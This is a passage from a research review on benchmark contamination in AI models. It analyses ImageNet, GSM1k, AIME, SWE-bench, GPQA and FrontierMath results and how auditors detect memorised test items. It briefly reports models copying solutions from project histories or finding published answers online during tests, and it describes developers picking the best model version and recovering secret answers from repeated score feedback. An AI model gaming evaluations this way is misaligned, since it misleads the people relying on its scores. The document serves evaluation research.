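Suppose a model scores 85% on the old problems and 78% on the new ones. If the new problems are 4 points harder for it, inflation accounts for only 3 points of the 7-point gap. If they are 4 points easier, inflation is 11 points. Sampling error shrinks as the sets grow, and researchers can calculate its likely size, but they have no such formula for the difference in difficulty.

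### How selection changed the ImageNet scores

Recht and colleagues faced this difficulty with ImageNet, a benchmark in which models name the object in a photograph. Researchers had competed on the same test photographs for almost a decade, and many suspected that models had become fitted to those images. Recht and colleagues therefore built a new test set of 10,000 photographs. They took these from the original source, Flickr, and from a similar period, and paid crowd workers to check the labels under the original instructions. Every model did worse on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

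They then built two more test sets from the same pool. For each photograph they knew the selection frequency, which is the share of workers who agreed that it showed the object named in its label. They had matched the set with the large drop to ImageNet's selection frequencies, and the models lost an average of 11.8 points on it. The models lost 3.2 points on a set of photographs that at least 70% of workers had selected, and gained 2.1 points on a set of the photographs that workers selected most often. All three sets had correct labels, but the choice of photographs changed the average score by 14 points.

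Even the matched set was probably harder than the original. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a bias in the matching. Only about ten workers judged each photograph, so selection frequency was a noisy measure. A photograph that eight out of ten workers selected might be one that 80% of all workers would select, or a less clear one that happened to get more votes than it usually would. The Flickr pool contained more unclear photographs than ImageNet, whose creators had already filtered theirs, so a new photograph with eight votes was more likely to be one of the less clear ones. After Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again and corrected for this bias, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Attributing the whole drop to inflation would therefore have overestimated the inflation at least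 threefold.

### GSM1k

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, applied the design to GSM8K. They paid annotators to write a matching set, GSM1k, without help from language models. Each annotator saw three GSM8K questions and wrote a new one with a set number of steps. In one question, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to make $24, so he has to sell them at $44 each. Other annotators solved each question without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded the questions whose answers differed, about a third of the 2,108 drafts. Because models make more mistakes with large numbers, the researchers also dropped questions until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, which left 1,205 questions.

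Three checks tested how closely the new questions matched GSM8K. People who saw four GSM8K questions and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K questions in 15 minutes, and 4.36 of the new ones. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8K did about equally well on both sets. None of these checks could detect a difference of a few points. Fourteen people are too few, and the old models probably solved hardly any questions of either kind.

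Among the models the researchers tested between April and July 2024, the largest drops were about 8 points. Nearly all Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new questions, whatever their size. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. Many little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did substantially worse. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models, which were among the strongest at the time, scored about the same on both sets, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new one.

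This spread is more convincing than any single gap. If the new questions had been harder, models with similar scores on GSM8K should have lost similar amounts, but some lost several points and others none. For any one model, a gap of less than about 3 points could be chance. The solving speeds and the Claude results suggest that GSM1k was, if anything, slightly easier than GSM8K. If so, the drops understate how much the GSM8K scores were inflated.

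The reason the strongest models had no gap is less clear. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been able to solve the questions without having seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and they doubt that the company protected only its largest model from contamination. Strong models would also get few of the questions wrong without recall, so recall could add little to their scores.

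The models with large gaps could still do mathematics. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new questions but solved more than half of them, about as many as Llama2-70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the cause of the gaps. If a model has memorised GSM8K's test questions, it should give their text a high probability. Models that gave the text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36 (p = 0.03), with clear exceptions. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest gaps but gave the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models' training data included a few GSM8K questions, but these models had almost no gap.

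The researchers suggest two other causes. Developers may have collected training data similar to the benchmark, or they may have released whichever version of a model scored best on it. Unless the similar data consisted of rewritten GSM8K questions, it should have helped almost as much with GSM1k, since people could hardly tell the two sets apart. Choosing the best version would produce only a small gap. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so the best of twenty equally good versions would score about 2 points too high.

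### AIME 2024 and the human yardstick

Mathematics competitions publish new problems every year, so researchers do not have to write their own. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a project that tests models on competitions soon after they take place, compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

One year's problems may be harder than the next year's, so the comparison uses the human participants' scores as a baseline. Suppose that the top 10% of participants solved at least 60% of the problems in 2025, but only 50% in 2024. A model that solved 60% in 2025 should have solved about 50% in 2024. If it solved 65% in 2024, its score is 15 points higher than expected, although its scores for the two years differ by only 5 points.

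Many models scored above the expected score on AIME 2024, often by 10 to 20 points. QwQ-32B-Preview scored about 40 points above it, which Balunovic and colleagues call a sign of "extreme contamination". The excess was much smaller on HMMT, a harder student competition. Balunovic and colleagues think this is because HMMT is less well known, so developers are less likely to have its problems in their training data.

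The yardstick works only if whatever makes a year's problems harder for people makes them equally harder for models, which may not be true. Across four competitions in 2025, the models solved an average of 65% of the algebra problems but 49% of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. A year with more combinatorics problems could therefore be harder for models without being harder for people.

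The AIME also has only 30 problems a year. Balunovic and colleagues calculate a 9-point margin of error for a model that solves about half of them, but they treat four attempts at the same problem as four independent results. Such a model's score could easily change by more than 9 points on a different set of 30 problems. The number of models above the line is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same problems, and a few unusual ones would have affected them all. The result for QwQ-32B-Preview is stronger evidence, because that model stood out from others tested on the same problems.

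Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems online. One problem asks for the sum of the number bases above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7, and someone on Quora had already asked when b + 7 divides 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 has to divide 56. That leaves b = 21 and b = 49, so the answer is 70. Most of the eight were among the easier problems, and the researchers say the overlap does not affect the overall results. Models released after the 2025 competition could have trained on all 30 problems, so for those models the comparison could miss contamination entirely.

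Models with inflated scores on the 2024 problems could still do well on new ones. OpenAI released o3-mini a few days before the 2025 AIME, and at its highest setting the model solved 86.7% of the problems, compared with 84.4% for the top 1% of human participants.

### University proofs with and without online solutions

Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, found no clear sign of inflation. They collected 272 proof problems at upper-undergraduate and early graduate level from textbooks and examinations, and reworded all of them. They then used o3-deep-research, an OpenAI model that searches the web, to look for complete solutions. A solution counted only if it was for the same problem, however worded, and not for a similar or more general one. The search found solutions to 88 problems and none to 126. The researchers left out the other 58, including all 19 in graph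 theory, because the results were ambiguous.

Five models wrote a proof for each problem. Human experts, all with doctoral-level training in mathematics or theoretical computer science, graded the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, using a rubric for each problem. A complete proof with a small oversight received 0.9, for example, and one with several small mistakes received 0.5. The average score was 0.826 on problems with online solutions and 0.809 on the others. The difference of 0.017 is not statistically significant (p = 0.32). The share of proofs that scored at least 0.9 was also almost the same, at 70.4% and 69.3%. No single model had a significant difference:

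| Model | Score with online solutions minus score without | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | +0.067 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.015 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | +0.009 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 0.000 | 1.00 |
| o3-deep-research | −0.002 | 0.94 |

In discrete mathematics, models scored 0.10 higher on problems with online solutions than on those without, but in combinatorics they scored 0.19 lower. In abstract algebra, which had about 20 problems of each kind, the difference was 0.009.

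Gonzalez and colleagues attribute the result to the kind of task. A proof requires a long argument, and the graders took marks off when a model combined memorized fragments without a complete chain of reasoning. This explanation is plausible because a model can memorize an AIME answer, which is a single number, without memorizing anything else about the problem. To recite a proof, it has to get hundreds of tokens right, and the small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained had difficulty doing this even after training on many copies. The rewording would have made word-for-word recitation even harder.

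An alternative explanation is that the search did not separate the problems the models had seen from those they had not. All the problems came from existing sources, and many well-known textbooks circulate as PDFs with solution manuals. A developer's training data may include books and documents that a web search does not find. If a model had trained on solutions to 90% of the problems in the first group and 60% of those in the second, and each solution raised its average score on that problem by 0.10, the difference between the groups would be only 0.03. The study was too imprecise to distinguish 0.03 from zero, since the 95% interval for the overall difference, calculated from the published figures, runs from about −0.02 to 0.05. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2 alone, the interval extends to about 0.16.

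The result for o3-deep-research is compatible with both explanations. The model could search the web while it worked and was encouraged in its instructions to check intermediate results that way, but it did no better on problems with online solutions. Such solutions may help little with this kind of task, or the model may not have looked for them.

A difference in difficulty could also hide an effect. Gonzalez and colleagues did not match the two groups for difficulty, and people may be more likely to ask for and post solutions to hard problems. If so, the models could have gained from the solutions and still scored about the same on both groups. To settle this, researchers could have the same experts write new problems at the same level and grade the models' proofs the same way.

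Finally, the comparison provides little evidence about whether models rely on remembered methods. A model that knows a standard method well could use it whether or not the solution to a particular problem was online. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that success on their problems reflects "genuine mathematical deduction", but elsewhere in the paper they describe the models as mainly "retrieval engines" that use advanced theorems when a direct argument gets complicated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed every problem on ordinary differential equations, where many proofs follow a standard method, but only 27.3% in combinatorics, where a proof often needs a new construction.

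### When rankings survive inflated scores

People often use benchmarks to choose between models, and for that purpose the models' order matters more than their scores. The argument that this order can stay much the same on new problems comes mainly from the ImageNet replication. Every model lost accuracy on the new photographs, but the ranking hardly changed. The first-place model moved to third, the fourth-place model moved to first, and AlexNet, a much older model, stayed in 64th.

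Recht and colleagues found that a simple formula described the new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

Models that score 70% and 80% on the old test would score about 57.5% and 68.6% on the new one, so the better model's lead grows from 10 points to about 11. If years of competition had fitted newer models more closely to the old photographs, their lead should have shrunk on the new test.

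They also give a simple model of why harder tests can preserve the order. Suppose that each AI model has a single level of skill, s, and that the difficulty of the photographs follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Under their assumptions, the AI model's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With σ = 1 and μ = 0, models with skills of 2 and 1 score 92% and 76%. If the average difficulty rises to 1, they score 76% and 50%. Both do much worse, but the more skilled model is still ahead, as it would be at any other difficulty.

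The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has extended this argument. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes how competition encourages gaming and researchers can overfit to a test. But a summary with the same title on his institute's website calls rankings, rather than scores, the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. One piece of evidence is ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that its creators made as different from ImageNet as they could, apart from its size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), Salaudeen and Hardt compared six designs, and the improvements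 from one to the next were also similar in size on both datasets.

Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out score inflation that affected all models about equally. Such inflation would not distort rankings. In the earlier calculation, the stronger model, B, stayed ahead of A when both had seen the same items.

The argument fails when models differ in their exposure to the test items. ImageNet researchers usually trained their models on the same fixed set of images, and in the ImageNot experiment every design had the same training data. Developers of language models choose their own data, so one model may have seen many of the test items and another none. The weaker model can then score higher, as A did when only A had seen the items. GSM1k provides real examples of unequal inflation, where a Phi model and a Claude model with the same score on GSM8K could be several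 points apart on the new questions.

Rankings can also mislead when models have had unequal practice with a type of question, even if none has seen the test items. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that some model families looked markedly better than others, but the advantage disappeared once every model had the same preparation. Wang and Heckel found that rankings on GSM8K and on a set of altered GSM8K problems were consistent even before the models had equal preparation, as one would expect if practice for the first also helps with the second. Rankings on MathQA, another set of mathematics word problems, were quite different from those on GSM8K until Wang and Heckel gave all the models equal preparation.

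## Audits of what released models remember

Comparing scores on old and new problems can show that a model does worse on the new ones, but not what it remembers of the old ones. An auditor can check this directly by asking a released model to reproduce a test item or its solution. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of this kind, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. OpenAI itself had released SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and AI developers regularly quoted their scores on it when they launched new models.

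### Five hundred software faults

The original SWE-bench dates from 2023. Each item is based on a bug report or change request that programmers resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The model gets the report or request and the code as it was before the fix, and has to change the code so that it passes every hidden test. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is resolved, and others check that everything else still works.

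Some of the issue reports in the original SWE-bench were too vague, and some tests rejected good fixes. OpenAI therefore had three software engineers review each of 1,699 items, and in August 2024 it released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 items that had passed the review. OpenAI later audited this set to find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the items. In the six months before the audit, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%.

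### One model questions three others

OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about every item. GPT-5 had the item's identifier, description and tests, and the original programmers' fix. It had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal these details, and it could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much information each reply contained beyond what GPT-5 had supplied. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

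All three models reproduced original fixes or task text for some items. The most convincing example is Gemini's, for an item from the website framework Django about usernames that end in a line break. Given only the item's identifier, Gemini described the fault, named the right file and line numbers, and wrote out both lines that the fix changes.

The other two published examples are weaker evidence. In one, GPT-5 gave GPT-5.2 the hint that Django should not query its database when the username is missing. GPT-5.2 produced two lines of code that stop the login if either the username or the password is missing. These lines match the original fix, including the password check, which was not in the hint. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but GPT-5.2 put the lines too early in the function, before the code that looks for the username under another name. Its version could reject valid logins on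 a site that identifies people by email address.

Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. This shows that Opus had memorised part of Astropy, but not that it knew how to solve the test problem. The fix was to delete those lines, so any model taking the test can see them in the old code, and GPT-5's question had already described what the fix did.

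### Details that only the original fix contains

OpenAI also had engineers check the hardest items for mistakes, namely the 138 that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each item. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 items (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description never mentions, and in 18.8% they checked for extra features. The remaining flawed items had other problems.

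The task in one of the flawed items is to improve a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears in the original fix but not in the description. A model that makes the improvement perfectly still fails if it gives the function another name. Another item, from the mathematics library SymPy, describes only one of the three reports that the original fix dealt with, but its tests check all three.

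The 59.4% figure applies only to these 138 items. The 82 flawed items are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and the 362 items this audit did not review may include more.

On flawed items, a model that remembers the original fix has an advantage that programming skill cannot replace. One Django task has tests that require a new parameter called edit_only, which the description does not explicitly ask for. A programmer working from the description could hardly have guessed the name. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter had perhaps been added to Django "around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django 4.1 did introduce it.

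GPT-5.2 seems to have learned about the parameter from Django's release notes. A developer could therefore delete every copy of SWE-bench from the training data and still have this problem, unless it also deleted ordinary, useful documentation.

Flawed items can also distort the ranking of the best models. Suppose a benchmark has 420 sound items and 80 flawed ones, and two models each solve 95% of the sound ones, or 399. One also remembers the missing details for half of the flawed items, and the other for none. Their scores are 87.8% and 79.8%, although they are equally good at programming.

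### How many points come from memory

OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but gives no figures for this. It also does not report how many items each model could reproduce or estimate how many points of any model's score came from recall.

In the audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which account for 6.2 points of its score. Recall could have contributed more or less than this. The model may have guessed some of those solutions, since programmers tend to name things in predictable ways, and recall may also have helped it solve sound items.

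Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure the effect by disguising the projects. They reworded the reports, renamed files and functions, changed the order of functions within a file, and rewrote the code near the fault so that it did the same thing in a different way. Django's "QuerySet", for example, might become "LedgerSuite". The faults and the tests stayed the same. These are the results, in per cent of items solved:

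| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | 42.3 |

The Gemini model was tested on only the 300 items with the strongest signs of leakage, so its larger drop is not comparable with the others. In the other three models, renaming caused most of the drop, and rewording the reports made little or no difference.

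Disguising a problem might also make it harder. To check this, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 items newer than the model, and it solved 17.27% of them with or without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise doesn't add difficulty, but the evidence is weak because 17.27% of 110 is only 19 items. GPT-5.4-mini had lost about a quarter of its score on SWE-bench Verified, and the same proportional loss here would be only four or five items, which chance could easily hide.

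Even if the disguise is fair, remembered answers don't account for all the lost points. A programmer who has used Django for years would also slow down if somebody renamed everything in it. On one Django item, DeepSeek or GPT would once have gone almost straight to the faulty file.

In Chen and colleagues' case study, the model took 37 actions to fix the problem with the familiar names and 217 with the disguised ones, and it ended up with the same fix. Familiarity with a popular project is useful to people who work on it, so the drops of 6 to 14 points reflect both a real skill and an unknown amount of answer recall.

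Chen and colleagues also had experts reveal each report to the models piece by piece, without the code, and look for details in the answers that the models had not been shown. Every model recalled something about more than 65% of the items, and code or test details for more than 18%. The lower figure is more informative, because a model can often work out which file a fault is in without remembering it. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), an earlier study by Liang and colleagues found that models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% of the time for files from outside the benchmark.

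Some newer models reproduce much more code than others. *E2E-SWE* (2026) tested models on building whole programs from a specification, using programs whose original code is public on GitHub. It measured the share of each model's code made up of 12-token sequences that also occur in the original. This share was above half on 24 to 30 tasks each for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and on no tasks for eight other models.

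### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* lists 731 public tasks in four programming languages. When OpenAI questioned models about these tasks in the same way, it found fewer and milder cases of recall, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after five months and estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. Many of the broken tasks had the same flaws as the items in SWE-bench Verified. Others had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass.

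By then the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which means the top model solved about 587 tasks. The engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests were the main flaw in about 69 tasks, which leaves at least 36 that it passed despite some other flaw. Using the agents' counts instead leaves at least 26. The model may have remembered the missing details or inferred them from the surrounding code, or the reviewers may have been too strict. OpenAI has not published its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders cannot check which explanation is right.

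There were also signs of recall. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI added a note about memorisation to its own SWE-bench Pro score when it released GPT-5.5 in April. Anthropic likewise said in its notes for Claude Opus 4.7 that its checks had flagged some SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro problems for possible memorisation. Both companies continued to report the scores. As of November 2026, OpenAI had disowned both benchmarks, and Ganhotra was arguing that nobody should publish a leaderboard without audit results.

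Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings before OpenAI's retraction. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company had found some models copying solutions from the projects' histories. Models with web access have also found published answers during a test, which is why Anthropic lowered some of its scores on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark.

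### GPQA questions in a training set

SWE-bench audits have to infer what a model trained on, but the training data of Soofi S, a German and English model from a German research consortium, was published. In July 2026, outsiders found questions in that data from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, including its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond.

Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, explain how this happened. They meant to train the model on rephrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks. Their program selected questions labelled "train", which usually means that a benchmark's creators intended them for training. GPQA has no training questions. Its creators published the entire test as one file, and the hosting site Hugging Face labels such files "train" by default. The program therefore rephrased the test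 questions in English and German and added them to the training data. The same mistake added three other benchmarks, which the team had not used to evaluate the model.

The team had tracked scores during training and noticed nothing unusual. The model's GPQA Diamond score rose from 32.3% to 43.4% over the later stage of training, without a sudden jump. This 11.1-point gain did not stand out because, over the same period, the model also gained 9.0 points on science and mathematics questions from MMLU and 18.3 points on HumanEval.

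A comparison with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same design as Soofi S, gives a rough idea of how much of the gain came from the rephrased questions. According to the original version of The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), Soofi S scored 9.6 points higher than Nemotron on GPQA Diamond. The two were almost level on other English tests of knowledge and science. Soofi S led by 1.1 points on the MMLU science questions and 1.2 on ARC-Challenge, and trailed by 0.2 on MMLU-Pro. This suggests that the leaked questions added several points to its GPQA Diamond score, which would fit the effects Spiesberger and colleagues measured when they trained models on semantic duplicates. But GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so chance could explain some of the gap, and the two models' training data differed in many other ways.

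Droste and colleagues withdrew the GPQA scores, recalculated the averages for all the models they compared, and released a corrected dataset. They now check every benchmark's labels against its original publication, which should prevent this mistake. They also search the training data for strings of words that match test questions. This search would probably have missed the rephrased GPQA questions, because similar filters removed hardly any of the semantic duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found.

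Members of the consortium told The Decoder that the discovery was an argument for openness, because outsiders could find the questions only in public data. This seems right, because if the data had been secret, the higher GPQA score would have looked like ordinary progress.

### How often detection methods are wrong

Most developers keep their training data secret, so auditors have to rely on a model's behaviour. A common method is to give a model the first part of a test question and see whether it can complete the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often this method wrongly indicates that a model has seen a question before. The study used seven models and the 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026. The 2026 problems were newer than all seven models, and the 2025 problems were newer than four of them.

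No model completed any of the AIME problems exactly when given 40% or 60% of the text, but the models completed 8.6% of the problems when given 80%. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can guess without having seen the problem before. A looser criterion, which accepts a completion that shares most of its wording with the original, produced false alarms even when the models were given only 60% of the problem. The average false alarm rate was 2.1%, and the highest for any model was 6.7%.

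These rates change how one should interpret a positive result. Given 80% of each problem, Olmo 3 exactly completed 11.0% of MATH-500, but it also completed 11.7% of the AIME problems, so its MATH-500 result is weak evidence of memorisation. Given 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 8.8% of MATH-500 and none of the AIME problems, which is much better evidence that it had memorised some of MATH-500.

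Anand could not measure how often the method misses contamination, because that would require models whose exposure to each item is known. He does give a worrying example of how it might. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly when given the first 60% of each one. DeepSeek trained this model further to make one of its R1-Distill models, which completed only 2.6%. The further training may have removed the ability to recite the questions without removing the benefit of having seen them. Anand says his results are consistent with this but do not prove it.

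Completion tests also work badly if a model has trained on rephrased questions, as Soofi S did. For this case, *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes making the model answer at once, without writing out any reasoning. In one of its questions, six books make a stack 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, so the average book has 160 pages. A model that remembers this answer can give it immediately, even if the books are called "tomes". If the numbers are changed to five books, 15 inches and 90 pages to the inch, the model has to calculate the new answer, 270.

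Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had trained on GSM8K's practice questions. Without reasoning, it answered 45.8% of them correctly, and 42.0% after Lan and colleagues rephrased them, but only 33.4% after they changed the numbers. On GSM1k, which was published too late for the model to have seen it, changing the numbers made almost no difference (23.5% and 22.0%). These controls support the test, but Lan and colleagues tried it on too few clean models and benchmarks to establish its error rate. Like other tests that only change the numbers, it can detect whether a model remembers answers, but not whether it remembers how to solve the problems.

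A broader trial, *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026), applied three leading statistical methods to 25 models. Only 201 of 335 verdicts (60%) were correct. One method compares the probability a model assigns to the suspect questions with the probability it assigns to similar questions it has not seen. The method worked well when the two sets were closely matched, but when they differed in style, it could mistake the difference for a sign that the model had been trained on the suspect questions. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that published training data is still the most reliable basis for claiming that a model has not seen a test.

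## Keeping the problems secret

Examiners who cannot find out what a model trained on can try to keep their test out of its training data. They keep the questions private, run the test themselves and publish only the scores. Web crawls then cannot collect the questions, and nobody can rephrase them as practice material or post solutions. The GPQA questions got into Soofi S's training data only because the whole test was on a public website.

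Keeping a question secret doesn't hide everything it depends on, though. GPT-5.2 apparently learned the name edit_only from Django's release notes, which would have been public anyway.

### Ways around secrecy

Developers can prepare a model for a test they have not seen. They usually know its subject, format and level, often from a few published samples, and can train the model on similar questions. The MuSR experiment showed that such training can raise scores on unseen items as much as on the practised ones.

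Anyone allowed to take a test repeatedly can also learn from the scores. Suppose a secret test has 400 yes-or-no questions, and the examiner reveals only the total score. Someone who knows nothing about the subject fills in 101 answer sheets at random. The sheets typically score about 2 points above or below 50%. The person reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, which raises the average to about 52%. For each question, the person then submits the answer most sheets give. This final sheet will score about 66%.

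This trick fails if the answers are large numbers, because random guesses are almost never right. But a developer can still test many versions of a model and release the best one. This makes little difference on a test as long as GSM8K. On a test with 28 questions, if twenty versions could each solve half the questions and made independent mistakes, the best would score about 18 percentage points too high. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, which makes the gain smaller.

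Finally, some people always have access to a secret test. Its writers and reviewers have read it, and sometimes its funders have too. Testing a commercial model also means sending the questions to computers that the developer or a partner runs. *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a new mathematics benchmark with strict precautions. Only two reviewers could read a submission before its author agreed to its use, and they immediately deleted any that the author withdrew. But the organisers then gave the questions to seven commercial models, including GPT-5, and used GPT-5-Mini to compare the models' answers with the correct ones. GPT-5-Mini was not given the questions, but OpenAI's systems presumably handled both the questions and the correct answers, at different times. Nothing suggests that OpenAI used them.

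### FrontierMath and its owner

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation studying AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of original, unpublished mathematics problems. The first 300 problems form Tiers 1 to 3, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes as ranging from undergraduate level to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student. In 2025 Epoch AI added 50 research-level problems as Tier 4. According to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, the authors were mostly professors and postdocs, who each spent some weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into one question whose answer a computer can check.

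According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model can reason at length and run Python code, and then submits a short program that returns its answer. It gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. Epoch AI has made only twelve of the problems public.

OpenAI has seen most of the others. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the first 300 problems, and Epoch AI cannot share them with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model.

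Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports how many of the unpublished problems and solutions in the original version of the benchmark OpenAI had. Of the 290 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, OpenAI had all the questions and 237 of the solutions. In Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 problems, with solutions, and had not seen the other 20.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, replying to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, said there was a "verbal agreement" not to use the material for training. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI kept to it. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed the record score OpenAI reported for o3. But The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes him as adding that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it has tested the model on problems held back from OpenAI.

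Epoch AI later published such a comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro and reports that neither of the differences below is statistically significant. In Tiers 1 to 3, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 25 points, so access may have given a large advantage or none. In Tier 4, the model solved 7 of the 28 problems OpenAI had (25%) and 11 of the 20 OpenAI had never seen (55%), the opposite of what recall would produce. An exact test of this difference gives a p-value of about 0.07. The result was similar for an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that it solved eight problems over two runs, five of them among the 20 that OpenAI had not seen.

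These comparisons make it unlikely that OpenAI's models had simply memorised the Tier 4 solutions. But if practising on 28 of the real problems also helped the models solve the other 20, the comparisons would not show it.

### From 2% to 94%

In November 2024 the best models solved less than 2% of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* puts the best score at 24% after o3 and 40.7% by the end of 2025. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 50% on Tiers 1 to 3. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of the benchmark, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Benjamin Todd's review of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), gives a best score of 94% by September. Todd had predicted 32% by the end of the year.

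Tier 4 scores rose even faster. The best score was about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 unpublished problems that remained after the correction.

Part of the rise came from the correction. Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of the original problems, of which it corrected 135 and removed 12. If GPT-5.4 Pro had solved none of the faulty problems in Tiers 1 to 3, its score of 50% would mean it had solved about 87% of the sound ones, the same share that Fable 5 later solved on the corrected version. This is an extreme assumption, because a model can give the expected answer to a faulty problem. The same calculation for Tier 4 gives GPT-5.4 Pro only about 60%, well below Fable 5's 88%, so the models did also improve.

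The errors also provided an accidental test for recall. Correcting a wrong official answer takes a point from any model that had memorised it and gives one to any model that solves the problem correctly. The corrections should therefore lower the scores of models that rely on recall. Epoch AI reports that scores went up "across the board" and that rankings stayed similar. This suggests that no leading model owed much of its score to memorised answers, although Epoch AI may have corrected only the wording of some problems.

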